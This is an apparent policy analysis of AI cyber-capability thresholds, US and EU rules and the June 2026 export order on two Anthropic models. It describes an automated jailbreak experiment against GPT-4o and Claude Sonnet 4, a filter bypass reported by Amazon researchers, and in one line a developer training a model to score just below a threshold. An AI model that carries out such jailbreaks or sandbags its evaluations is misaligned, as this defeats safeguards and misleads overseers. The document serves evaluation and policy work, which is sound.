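Five copies of the small model attacked two older systems, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They asked for a phishing email, help breaking into a computer and instructions for making explosives. The copies shared successful attacks and recombined them over 15 rounds, for a total of 225 attacks on each target. GPT-4o judged Claude's answers, and a Claude model judged GPT-4o's. One of the researchers then read every answer the judges had scored as a success and counted only those with concrete steps someone could use to cause harm.

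| Measure | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks according to the AI judge | 60.9% | 40.0% |
| Usable harmful content according to the human reader | 45.8% | 0% |

The judge had often given Claude credit for well-organized refusals. A buyer who rejected every model with a jailbreak rate above 30% would reject both models, although only one had given usable help.

The figure of zero depends on one person's reading, and the team did not record the individual decisions. Three automated graders using a published scoring guide found harmful content in 2% to 12% of Claude's scored answers, partly because the guide gives credit for incomplete help. Two of the graders found it in 43% to 44% of GPT-4o's scored answers, and the third, which declined to score many of them, found it in 14%. All three put GPT-4o well above Claude, so the difference between the models is more reliable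 than either model's exact rate. Both models were out of date by mid-2026, and the experiment doesn't show how large the error would be for current models.

A better measure would count the harm an attack makes possible beyond what public tools already allow. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks works similarly.

### Who should have to assess the system?

A developer can't test every harness that others will build. Its evaluation shows what it got from the model with its own prompts, tools and budget, and someone with a better harness may get more. Riegler and colleagues therefore treat a developer's capability figure as a lower bound. They want developers to publish the figure as a lower bound, along with the test conditions, and to test especially thoroughly before releasing weights.

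They argue that whoever controls a complete system and can foresee what it will do should have the duty to assess it. In their experiment, that is the person who assembles the harness. EU law already has similar rules. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that builds someone else's software into a product must check that software and remains responsible for the product's security. Under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of its provider.

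The AI Act has no clear category for someone who builds only a harness. For example, a security firm might put an open-weight model into an attack harness for its own tests. It didn't develop the model and may never sell the harness. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as its provider only if the change uses more than about a third of the original training compute, and adding a harness uses none. One could argue that the firm is still a provider because it has "put into service" an AI system. Riegler and colleagues accept that a court might extend the rules this far, but consider the outcome uncertain because nobody wrote the rules with such a firm in mind.

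They propose a modest duty meant to make capability figures accurate. It would apply to evaluators, system builders and buyers who publish the figures or rely on them. It would not restrict attackers, who would ignore it. Some cases also need no new category. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI controlled the model, the tools and the environment, so it would bear the duty under any interpretation.

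Foreseeability is the harder condition because the builder of a harness can know its tools and permissions in detail and still be unable to predict what a new model will do with them. AISI, which built Zero Energy, expected it to last much longer than it did. A workable rule would probably have to require new tests whenever the model or the harness changes substantially, instead of relying on what the builder foresaw.

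### Does restricting the model buy time?

One objection is that restricting a frontier model gives defenders time to fix flaws, even if someone eventually gets the same results with another model and a good harness. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes a related argument about a "defender's window" in which defenders can use advanced AI to find and repair weaknesses before offensive capabilities become widely available.

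Riegler and colleagues agree that restrictions are necessary and gain time, but argue that they gain less than people in the policy debate assume. A restriction can delay particular exploits against particular products, but GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos Preview within a month, and AISI suggested that cyber skill may be a by-product of general progress in coding and reasoning.

This reply is weaker than it seems, because ten runs of each model are too few to establish whether the two were equal, and because OpenAI, like Anthropic, can restrict its own models. The more important delay is the time until anyone can download a comparable model. In mid-2026 AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Counting four to six months from the announcement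 of GPT-6 Astra gives a date between January and March 2027, although AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat the most recent jumps.

A few months is a long time for an organization that can patch within hours, as the NCSC advises, but not for one that still runs equipment that can't be patched.

Another objection is that building a good harness takes expertise, so most attackers could do little without a frontier model. Riegler and colleagues concede this for the typical attacker, but answer that policy is aimed at states and organized criminals, who have the expertise, and that published harnesses are easy to reuse. But Amazon's and Microsoft's thresholds explicitly concern people of moderate or low skill. Jackson and colleagues describe one such criminal, who had limited technical ability and used an AI coding agent in 2025 to extort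 data from 17 organizations in a month. Restricting strong models seems most useful against people like this, at least until open-weight models catch up.

### Probabilistic thresholds

Jackson and colleagues propose a way to include attackers and defenders in the threshold itself. They want thresholds to be quantitative, with explicit uncertainty, and recommend Bayesian networks for this. A Bayesian network is a diagram of the factors that lead to an outcome, in which each factor has a probability that depends on the factors before it. Evaluators can update one part when new evidence arrives and recalculate the rest.

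Their case study is phishing, in which an attacker tricks people into giving up passwords or money. They break the effect of AI into several parts, including more realistic messages, better targeting, automated infrastructure, greater volume and improved countermeasures. They can assess each part using its own evidence, such as benchmark results, expert testing or crime reports.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this would work for a network attack. Suppose a company releases a model publicly, and there is a 50% chance that a criminal group gets access to it within a year, a 40% chance that a group with access attempts a major attack, and a 20% chance that the attempt succeeds. The overall probability is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 4%. If the company instead releases the model only to vetted users and this cuts the chance of access to 5%, the overall probability falls to 0.4%.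 With a limit of 1% a year, only the restricted release would be acceptable.

The method also makes better use of small samples. If an evaluator starts with no view about either model's success rate, Mythos Preview's 3 completions in 10 attempts, against the other model's 2 in 10, imply a probability of about 68% that Mythos Preview has the higher true success rate on the range. A network can include that probability directly, whereas a fixed pass mark would only record that one model passed and the other failed.

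Arranging estimates of AI risk in a network doesn't make them more reliable, so the problem that worried Koessler and colleagues remains. If each of the three probabilities in the example could be half or double the stated value, the result for the public release could be anywhere from 0.5% to 32%, a range that spans the limit. Jackson and colleagues don't propose a definitive threshold, and someone would still have to choose the acceptable level of risk. Their method would at least show which estimate the decision depends on, so evaluators would know what to measure next.

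## The classified US threshold for covered frontier models and the published alternatives

The US government has its own cyber capability threshold for AI models but, unlike the companies, keeps the wording classified. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, issued two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, directs officials to set the threshold and calls a model above it a "covered frontier model". The definitions in European law, state laws and bills in Congress are public, and most of them rely on training compute.

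### Section 3 of the order

Section 3 of the order, on the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* page, gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and determine the threshold at which a model is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, sets that threshold and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

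This test depends only on a model's cyber capability. Training compute, the developer's size and the user's purpose don't affect whether a model is covered. A model that could design pathogens but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

The second task was to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
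- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
- It can work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end at the release to partners, not the public release. The order sets no limit on how long partners can then have exclusive access to the model. Another section directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Coverage therefore affects when people get a model more than whether they get it.

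Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. The order sets no penalty for a developer who doesn't participate, and it doesn't specify what happens if officials object to what they find. It is also unclear who decides whether a particular model is covered, because the sentence about the NSA director refers to "such a determination", which could mean setting the threshold, applying it, or both.

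### What is known about the framework

An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers among the unanswered questions.

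The White House said it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. The article also cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only top-tier models from US developers and exempt lower-cost ones. If that is right, officials have narrowed the capability test, because a cheap or foreign model with the same hacking skill would not be reviewed. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. At the time, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was asking for the framework to be published.

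The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed with the president on 29 September, deals with company oversight rather than the threshold for covered frontier models. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments to internal controls, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by the board. The controls extend to biological and chemical threats and to models that hack systems unintentionally. The Accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

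Nothing in these accounts of the Accord suggests that it changed the NSA's threshold or the 30-day access period. The lawyers at Crowell & Moring thought the White House had apparently gone "in the other direction" since June, towards what the president called self-policing.

### Secret tests and secret thresholds

There are reasons to keep some of this secret. Semafor's columnist argues that the framework's real use is to give the government advance knowledge of what is coming, which could help with both cyber attack and defence and which a state would want to keep private anyway. A developer who knew the test tasks could also train a model to do well on them or to score just below the threshold.

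Both arguments justify hiding the tasks and the results, but they are much weaker reasons to hide the kind of ability that triggers a review. The columnist concedes that nobody approves medicines by secret methods or tests cars for safety in secret, and that secrecy here doesn't inspire confidence.

Because the threshold is classified, developers can't tell in advance whether it covers their models. They can ask, but only about a model that exists in some form, and asking is easier for companies that already deal with the White House. A wrong guess is most harmful to developers who publish their weights, because they can't recall a model after release.

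De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, accepts that reviewing such models before release is reasonable and proposes publishing the threshold while keeping the tests classified. Her precedent is export control, where for decades the US government published the encryption key lengths and hardware performance figures that triggered its rules but kept its assessment methods secret. For AI, officials would publish the categories of capability that lead to designation, the standard of evidence and how the NSA director decides. They would also publish a simple screen, based on compute or capability, so developers could predict before a training run ends whether a review is likely.

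The comparison with encryption is imperfect because an engineer can read a key length off a product's specification but has to test a model to learn whether it can break into a network. Publishing a pass mark for a secret test would help nobody. Publishing a description of the dangerous ability would help more, though such descriptions can be vague, judging by the companies' own thresholds. Officials could make them clearer by releasing a few retired test tasks as examples.

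De Mooy also wants procedural rules, none of which would reveal a test question. A review would have a maximum length, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. Developers would get written reasons and a right of appeal, and the public would get yearly figures on how many models officials had reviewed, how long the reviews took and their outcomes.

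A more ambitious proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would replace the single classified threshold with a published scale of hazard levels covering cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would sort models into these levels and set safeguards for each, as US agencies already do for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle pathogens. A scale avoids treating a model just above a single threshold very differently from one just below it, but the agencies would have to agree on several thresholds instead of one, and they would have six months to do so.

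### Is it a licence?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. It cites the export order that took two Anthropic models off the market ten days after the president disclaimed any licence requirement. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

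OpenAI's statements are good evidence that it held the model back because officials asked. The think tank infers that OpenAI complied because it feared being treated as Anthropic was, which is plausible. Both episodes came before the framework was final, so they show how the administration used its influence in June and July, not what the framework requires.

The administration answers in the order itself, which disclaims licensing and criticizes "overly burdensome regulation". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president repeated the preference for working with AI companies over regulating them when the White House presented the Accord. The administration's answer is legally sound. De Mooy, who is critical of the process, notes that an executive order can't create a mandatory licence unless Congress has already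 granted the power.

In practice, a company that expects trouble if it declines is not choosing freely. It may also be worse off than under an open licensing system, which would normally have criteria, deadlines and appeals. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organizations with early access in August and found no published rules for selecting them. The Center for American Progress worries that a White House could play favourites, for example by admitting one political party's national committee as a trusted partner and excluding the other's. It accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to grant that power explicitly, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

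### What the published definitions cover

| Law or bill | Main trigger | Other grounds or conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "High impact capabilities", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | The European Commission can designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact | In force, with duties for these models since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | A foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" | Most duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
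| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Main duties fall on large developers | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | 10²⁶ operations | Transparency duties, independent audits and security testing | Bill in Congress |

The EU's compute figure creates only a presumption. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the provider of a model above 10²⁵ operations can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the figure, after considering factors such as its size, benchmark results, the tools it can use and how many businesses use it. A small model that was exceptionally good at hacking could therefore be covered, but only after an official decision.

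A definition that refers to the most advanced models shifts to newer models as the technology improves. It suits a law about the frontier better than one about offensive AI, because a model that can break into hospital networks is still dangerous after a better one is released.

SB 53 counts the operations used in the original training run and in later fine-tuning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The law addresses offensive use only through its definition of catastrophic risk. One part of that definition covers a model that carries out a cyber attack with "no meaningful human oversight", if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. That part might not apply to an attack that a criminal supervised step by step.

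The original version of the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, also required more than $100 million in compute costs, and it covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost over $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law.

Another federal bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders of any serious incident reported to it, according to De Mooy. Congress would get information it now lacks, but too late to help decide whether a model needs review before release. The Frontier Act, a slimmer bill on transparency, audits and emergency powers, keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for its basic duties. Congress had passed no general law on frontier models by 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive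 was still proposing what one should contain.

Unlike these published triggers, the NSA's threshold measures cyber skill directly, and it is probably a better match for the danger. But a developer can calculate its position under SB 53, whereas it can't determine its position under the order because the threshold is classified.

### Why legislators still count operations

De Mooy lists three reasons compute is attractive as a threshold: regulators can measure it, developers know it before training, and it depends on expensive hardware. Developers can't test a model before training it, so legislators have found few other triggers for duties that apply during training.

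Compute thresholds have the weaknesses that Gupta and Reddie describe in their critique. Suppose a certain hacking skill takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, and better methods halve the requirement each year. After two years the same skill would take 10²⁶ operations, and any further improvement would put the model below the American threshold. Training that uses little compute can also add skills after the main run without taking a model over the threshold. Raising the threshold would make these problems worse, but lowering it would cover many harmless models.

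De Mooy would therefore use any published number as an administrative screen, not a definition of risk. Models above it would undergo tests for dangerous capabilities, and regulators would also consider later modifications, whether the developer publishes the weights, and how widely people use the model. This is close to how Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute. Such a screen keeps testing costs down, but a small model below the number would go untested unless another rule covers it.

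In June, Anthropic proposed combining compute and financial thresholds. Its framework would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Officials would review the criteria at least once a year and eventually replace the compute threshold with capability thresholds. The financial thresholds would exempt universities and start-ups, even if they trained a dangerous model.

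### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, go further and propose a threshold based on the company. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company would have duties across all its frontier AI work, including how it trains, tests and secures its models.

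They accept that laws often use proxies but argue that compute is a poor one. Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. That same month, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason before answering, and it improved when it had more computing time to think. A count of training operations doesn't include that time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold.

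Counting training compute has also become harder. Developers use models to generate training data, restart failed runs from saved checkpoints and may soon let models keep learning after release. Legislators would have to decide whether each of these counts as training. If states decided differently, a model could be covered in one but not another.

According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, a direct capability trigger gives companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring them under regulation. The NSA's benchmark partly avoids this problem because the government does the testing, but under a voluntary framework the developer still decides whether to submit the model.

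They argue against regulating uses because nobody can list the uses of a general-purpose model in advance, and because a user can't detect a flaw the developer trained into it. They also argue that such rules can apply very widely, and that a 2025 Texas bill might have required a small business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media.

The argument for regulating companies is strong where the danger arises before release, as it did in the internal test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Under this approach, a company that spends billions on research would have had duties throughout, including during the test. Company regulation also covers risks from unguarded algorithmic secrets, disloyal employees and dozens of small models working together, which a threshold for a single model would not cover.

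A company could evade the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already disregard such arrangements in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that the few firms at the frontier would find it hard to hide. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for dangerous models behind the frontier. This gap is serious for cyber attack, because open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, and a criminal group or small firm that puts an open-weight model into a good harness may spend a tiny fraction of $1 billion. Foreign developers may also be beyond the reach of US law.

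Spending also doesn't measure offensive capability. Two companies with the same budget would have the same duties even if only one had built a model that could write exploits, so regulators would still need a capability test to decide which models require stronger safeguards. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for such a test, and for hybrid triggers in which training one large model brings the whole company under regulation.

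### Power to stop a training run

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to give the government some of the power that the June order disclaims. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. The last would let the government block training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that in June Anthropic had asked only for a power to block or delay deployment.

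Blocking training is harder than blocking a release because the model to be judged doesn't exist yet. Officials could test the model at intervals during training, or judge the developer's latest finished model and delay training the next one until safeguards are adequate. Anthropic did something similar to the second method when it postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment.

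Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think regulating models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, they warn that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". The objection is stronger for loss of control than for cyber attack, where evaluators can watch a model take over a test network. But even a good cyber test sets only a lower bound on what the model could do with better tools.

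Others doubt the rules would have force. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the risk assessments but asks who would audit them, and notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy. Common Dreams reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told readers to judge Anthropic by its lobbying. The only federal bill the company had promoted was an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only in cases of imminent catastrophe. Bullock agrees with much of the essay, so his criticism is a reason to doubt Anthropic's support for a strong law, not an argument against such a law.

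President Trump has argued that strict rules could slow the United States and let China catch up. Amodei also opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He responds to Trump's argument by proposing tighter export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, which he thinks would preserve enough of a lead for American companies to proceed more carefully.

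Congress would also have to decide who can order a developer to stop. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan under which licensed private verifiers would monitor the most powerful models. If a verifier found a model too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. The developer could contest the evidence in court, a chance the June order does not give. An agency could act faster, which matters most when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, because they cannot be recalled afterward.

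## The June 2026 export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. It offered Claude Fable 5 to the public with filters that block most help with hacking. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work under Project Glasswing, its trusted-access programme. On 12 June the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use either version.

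### Eighteen days in June

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) traces the order to the evening of Thursday 11 June, when Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about its researchers' report of a jailbreak of Fable 5. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details.

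The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Broadly, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, so the order also covered many of Anthropic's own staff. Americans could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it cut off every customer that night.

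Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter that Lutnick sent on 26 June. He wrote that he had evaluated the "diversion risks" and decided that appropriate safeguards were in place. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organizations named in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the version with the stronger safeguards, stayed restricted.

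A third letter, dated 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic at first restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organizations.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic made four commitments to the government as well:

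- Officials get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and can test the safeguards too.
- Anthropic quickly notifies them of significant jailbreaks.
- It provides staff and computing power for joint research.
- It works towards a shared voluntary standard for the industry.

All three tests affected the outcome. Officials acted because they feared what the model could do once someone bypassed its filters. Their legal basis included a rule about use by foreign military intelligence. The first relief went to users the secretary had approved by name. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, sees a wider shift from controlling artefacts, such as hardware and model weights, towards controlling who may use a model, under what conditions and for what purpose. Reddie, who co-wrote *The LLM Mirage*,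 adds that this makes AI companies responsible for monitoring their users and judging their intent.

### An end-use rule for every foreign user

Lutnick cited two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in an analysis on Mondaq. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

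The other power is section 744.22 of the export regulations, an end-use control. It lets the department require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in listed countries, including China and Russia. The department tells the exporter in an unpublished "is-informed" letter, which takes effect immediately.

These letters are normally narrow. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used them fairly regularly to require licences for chip exports to particular Chinese buyers. National Law Review recounts that a letter in April 2025 covered exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. The June letter named two models but covered every foreign person, whatever they wanted the models for. A Canadian programmer working on software for lawyers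 and a Russian intelligence officer both needed a licence. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking skills gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but they found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on that ground.

The order was too broad for an end-use control, and someone hiding their purpose could still get around it. One possible defence of its breadth is that a rule limited to known military users would be easy to evade when the product is a website, since an intelligence officer can open an account under a false name. But the order did not restrict US users, so the same officer could recruit an American or set up a US company.

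The emerging-technology power suits a broad order better because it concerns the item rather than the buyer. But the Act requires the department to follow an interagency and public notice process before it identifies an emerging technology. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked whether the department had done so (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked for the evidence of a military intelligence risk and whether other public models had the same capability.

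Mayer Brown suggests a more open alternative, in which officials could publish a control once they know which technical parameters worry them. The control would go in a temporary category that the regulations already provide for new items, and other developers could then check their own models against it.

### Is a prompt an export?

Customers of Fable 5 send prompts to Anthropic's servers and get answers back, but they never receive the model. Officials therefore had to treat something in that exchange as an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three candidates.

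| What counts as the export | Whom the control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff who handle the weights, and anyone who gets a copy | Ordinary customers never get the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as attack software | Most answers contain nothing of the kind |
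| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Remote use of software has not traditionally counted as an export |

The letter appears to have relied on the broadest of these. The regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". The dispute is over whether answering a prompt counts as a release.

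Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to Fable probably isn't an export. In a 2016 rule, BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable user sees neither the weights nor the source code. BIS also published advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Companies have relied on these opinions ever since, and they were still on the bureau's website in June.

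The department's best reply may be that a foreign laboratory can eventually acquire some of Fable's capability by training its own model on Fable's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from the version of a program that computers run. Engineers can do this with enough work, yet the regulations expressly exclude that version from the deemed-export rule. The analogy fits the wording of the rule well but is less persuasive on policy, since distillation may be much more practical at scale than reconstructing code by hand.

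Rozenshtein's theory about dangerous answers avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. It would support controlling answers such as working exploits for controlled systems, but hardly answers that help a foreign customer with a spreadsheet. It would justify a total ban only if Anthropic's filters could not separate the two kinds of answer, and the parties disagreed about whether they could.

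In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. Critics of the order take the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. The bill is some evidence of that, but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency arguably already has.

Sanctions law would not have been an easy substitute. The Treasury has used it to stop companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia, but Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

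### What the Amazon report showed

Anthropic published its account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), on the night of the shutdown. The company said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

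Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case in Amazon's report, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

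A bypass of the filters can be genuine and still do little harm, because Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably innocent so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this safety margin unusually wide for Fable 5. Anthropic says Amazon's researchers got only requests within that margin past the filters.

The administration has said less publicly. Lutnick's letter mentioned military intelligence but no particular incident. The fullest public account came from David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who still advises the president. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to bypass the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei declined and the government then acted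 "reluctantly". According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. A Lawfare writer likewise thinks that when officials raised their concern, the company "blew them off". A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release, while an official told Axios that the administration had tried to delay it.

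Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported another possible reason for the order, a suspicion that a group linked to China had obtained access to Mythos. Unlike the jailbreak, this would explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners, so a way around Fable's filters didn't change the risk from it. But the report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

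Anthropic and government officials disagreed largely because they were assessing different things. Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had produced and compared it with what anyone could get elsewhere. Officials seem to have looked at the model behind the filters. One told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

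*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the same choice in general terms. A government can restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary could already do, or it can restrict any model with a sensitive capability. The narrower approach avoids burdening American firms for no gain, but officials have to know what every other model in the world can do. The broader approach is easier to run and allows for precaution, which matters because nobody can "un-export" a capability after it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

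The argument for precaution was strongest on the Friday. Officials knew that someone had got past a safeguard on a model whose unfiltered version finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's comparison covered only the flaws in Amazon's report and could not rule out that a variation on the method would reach something worse. A few days' pause while both sides tested this would have been reasonable. Keeping Fable 5 offline for 18 days is harder to justify, and so is a rule based on nationality, since a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal. Anthropic also reports that testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

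Some observers suspected a different motive, because Anthropic was already in court with the administration over a Pentagon blacklisting. Lutnick lifted the order quickly, which is some evidence against that view but doesn't rule it out.

### Scoring a jailbreak by what it adds

The two sides had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. After the models returned, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores.

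| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can already do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
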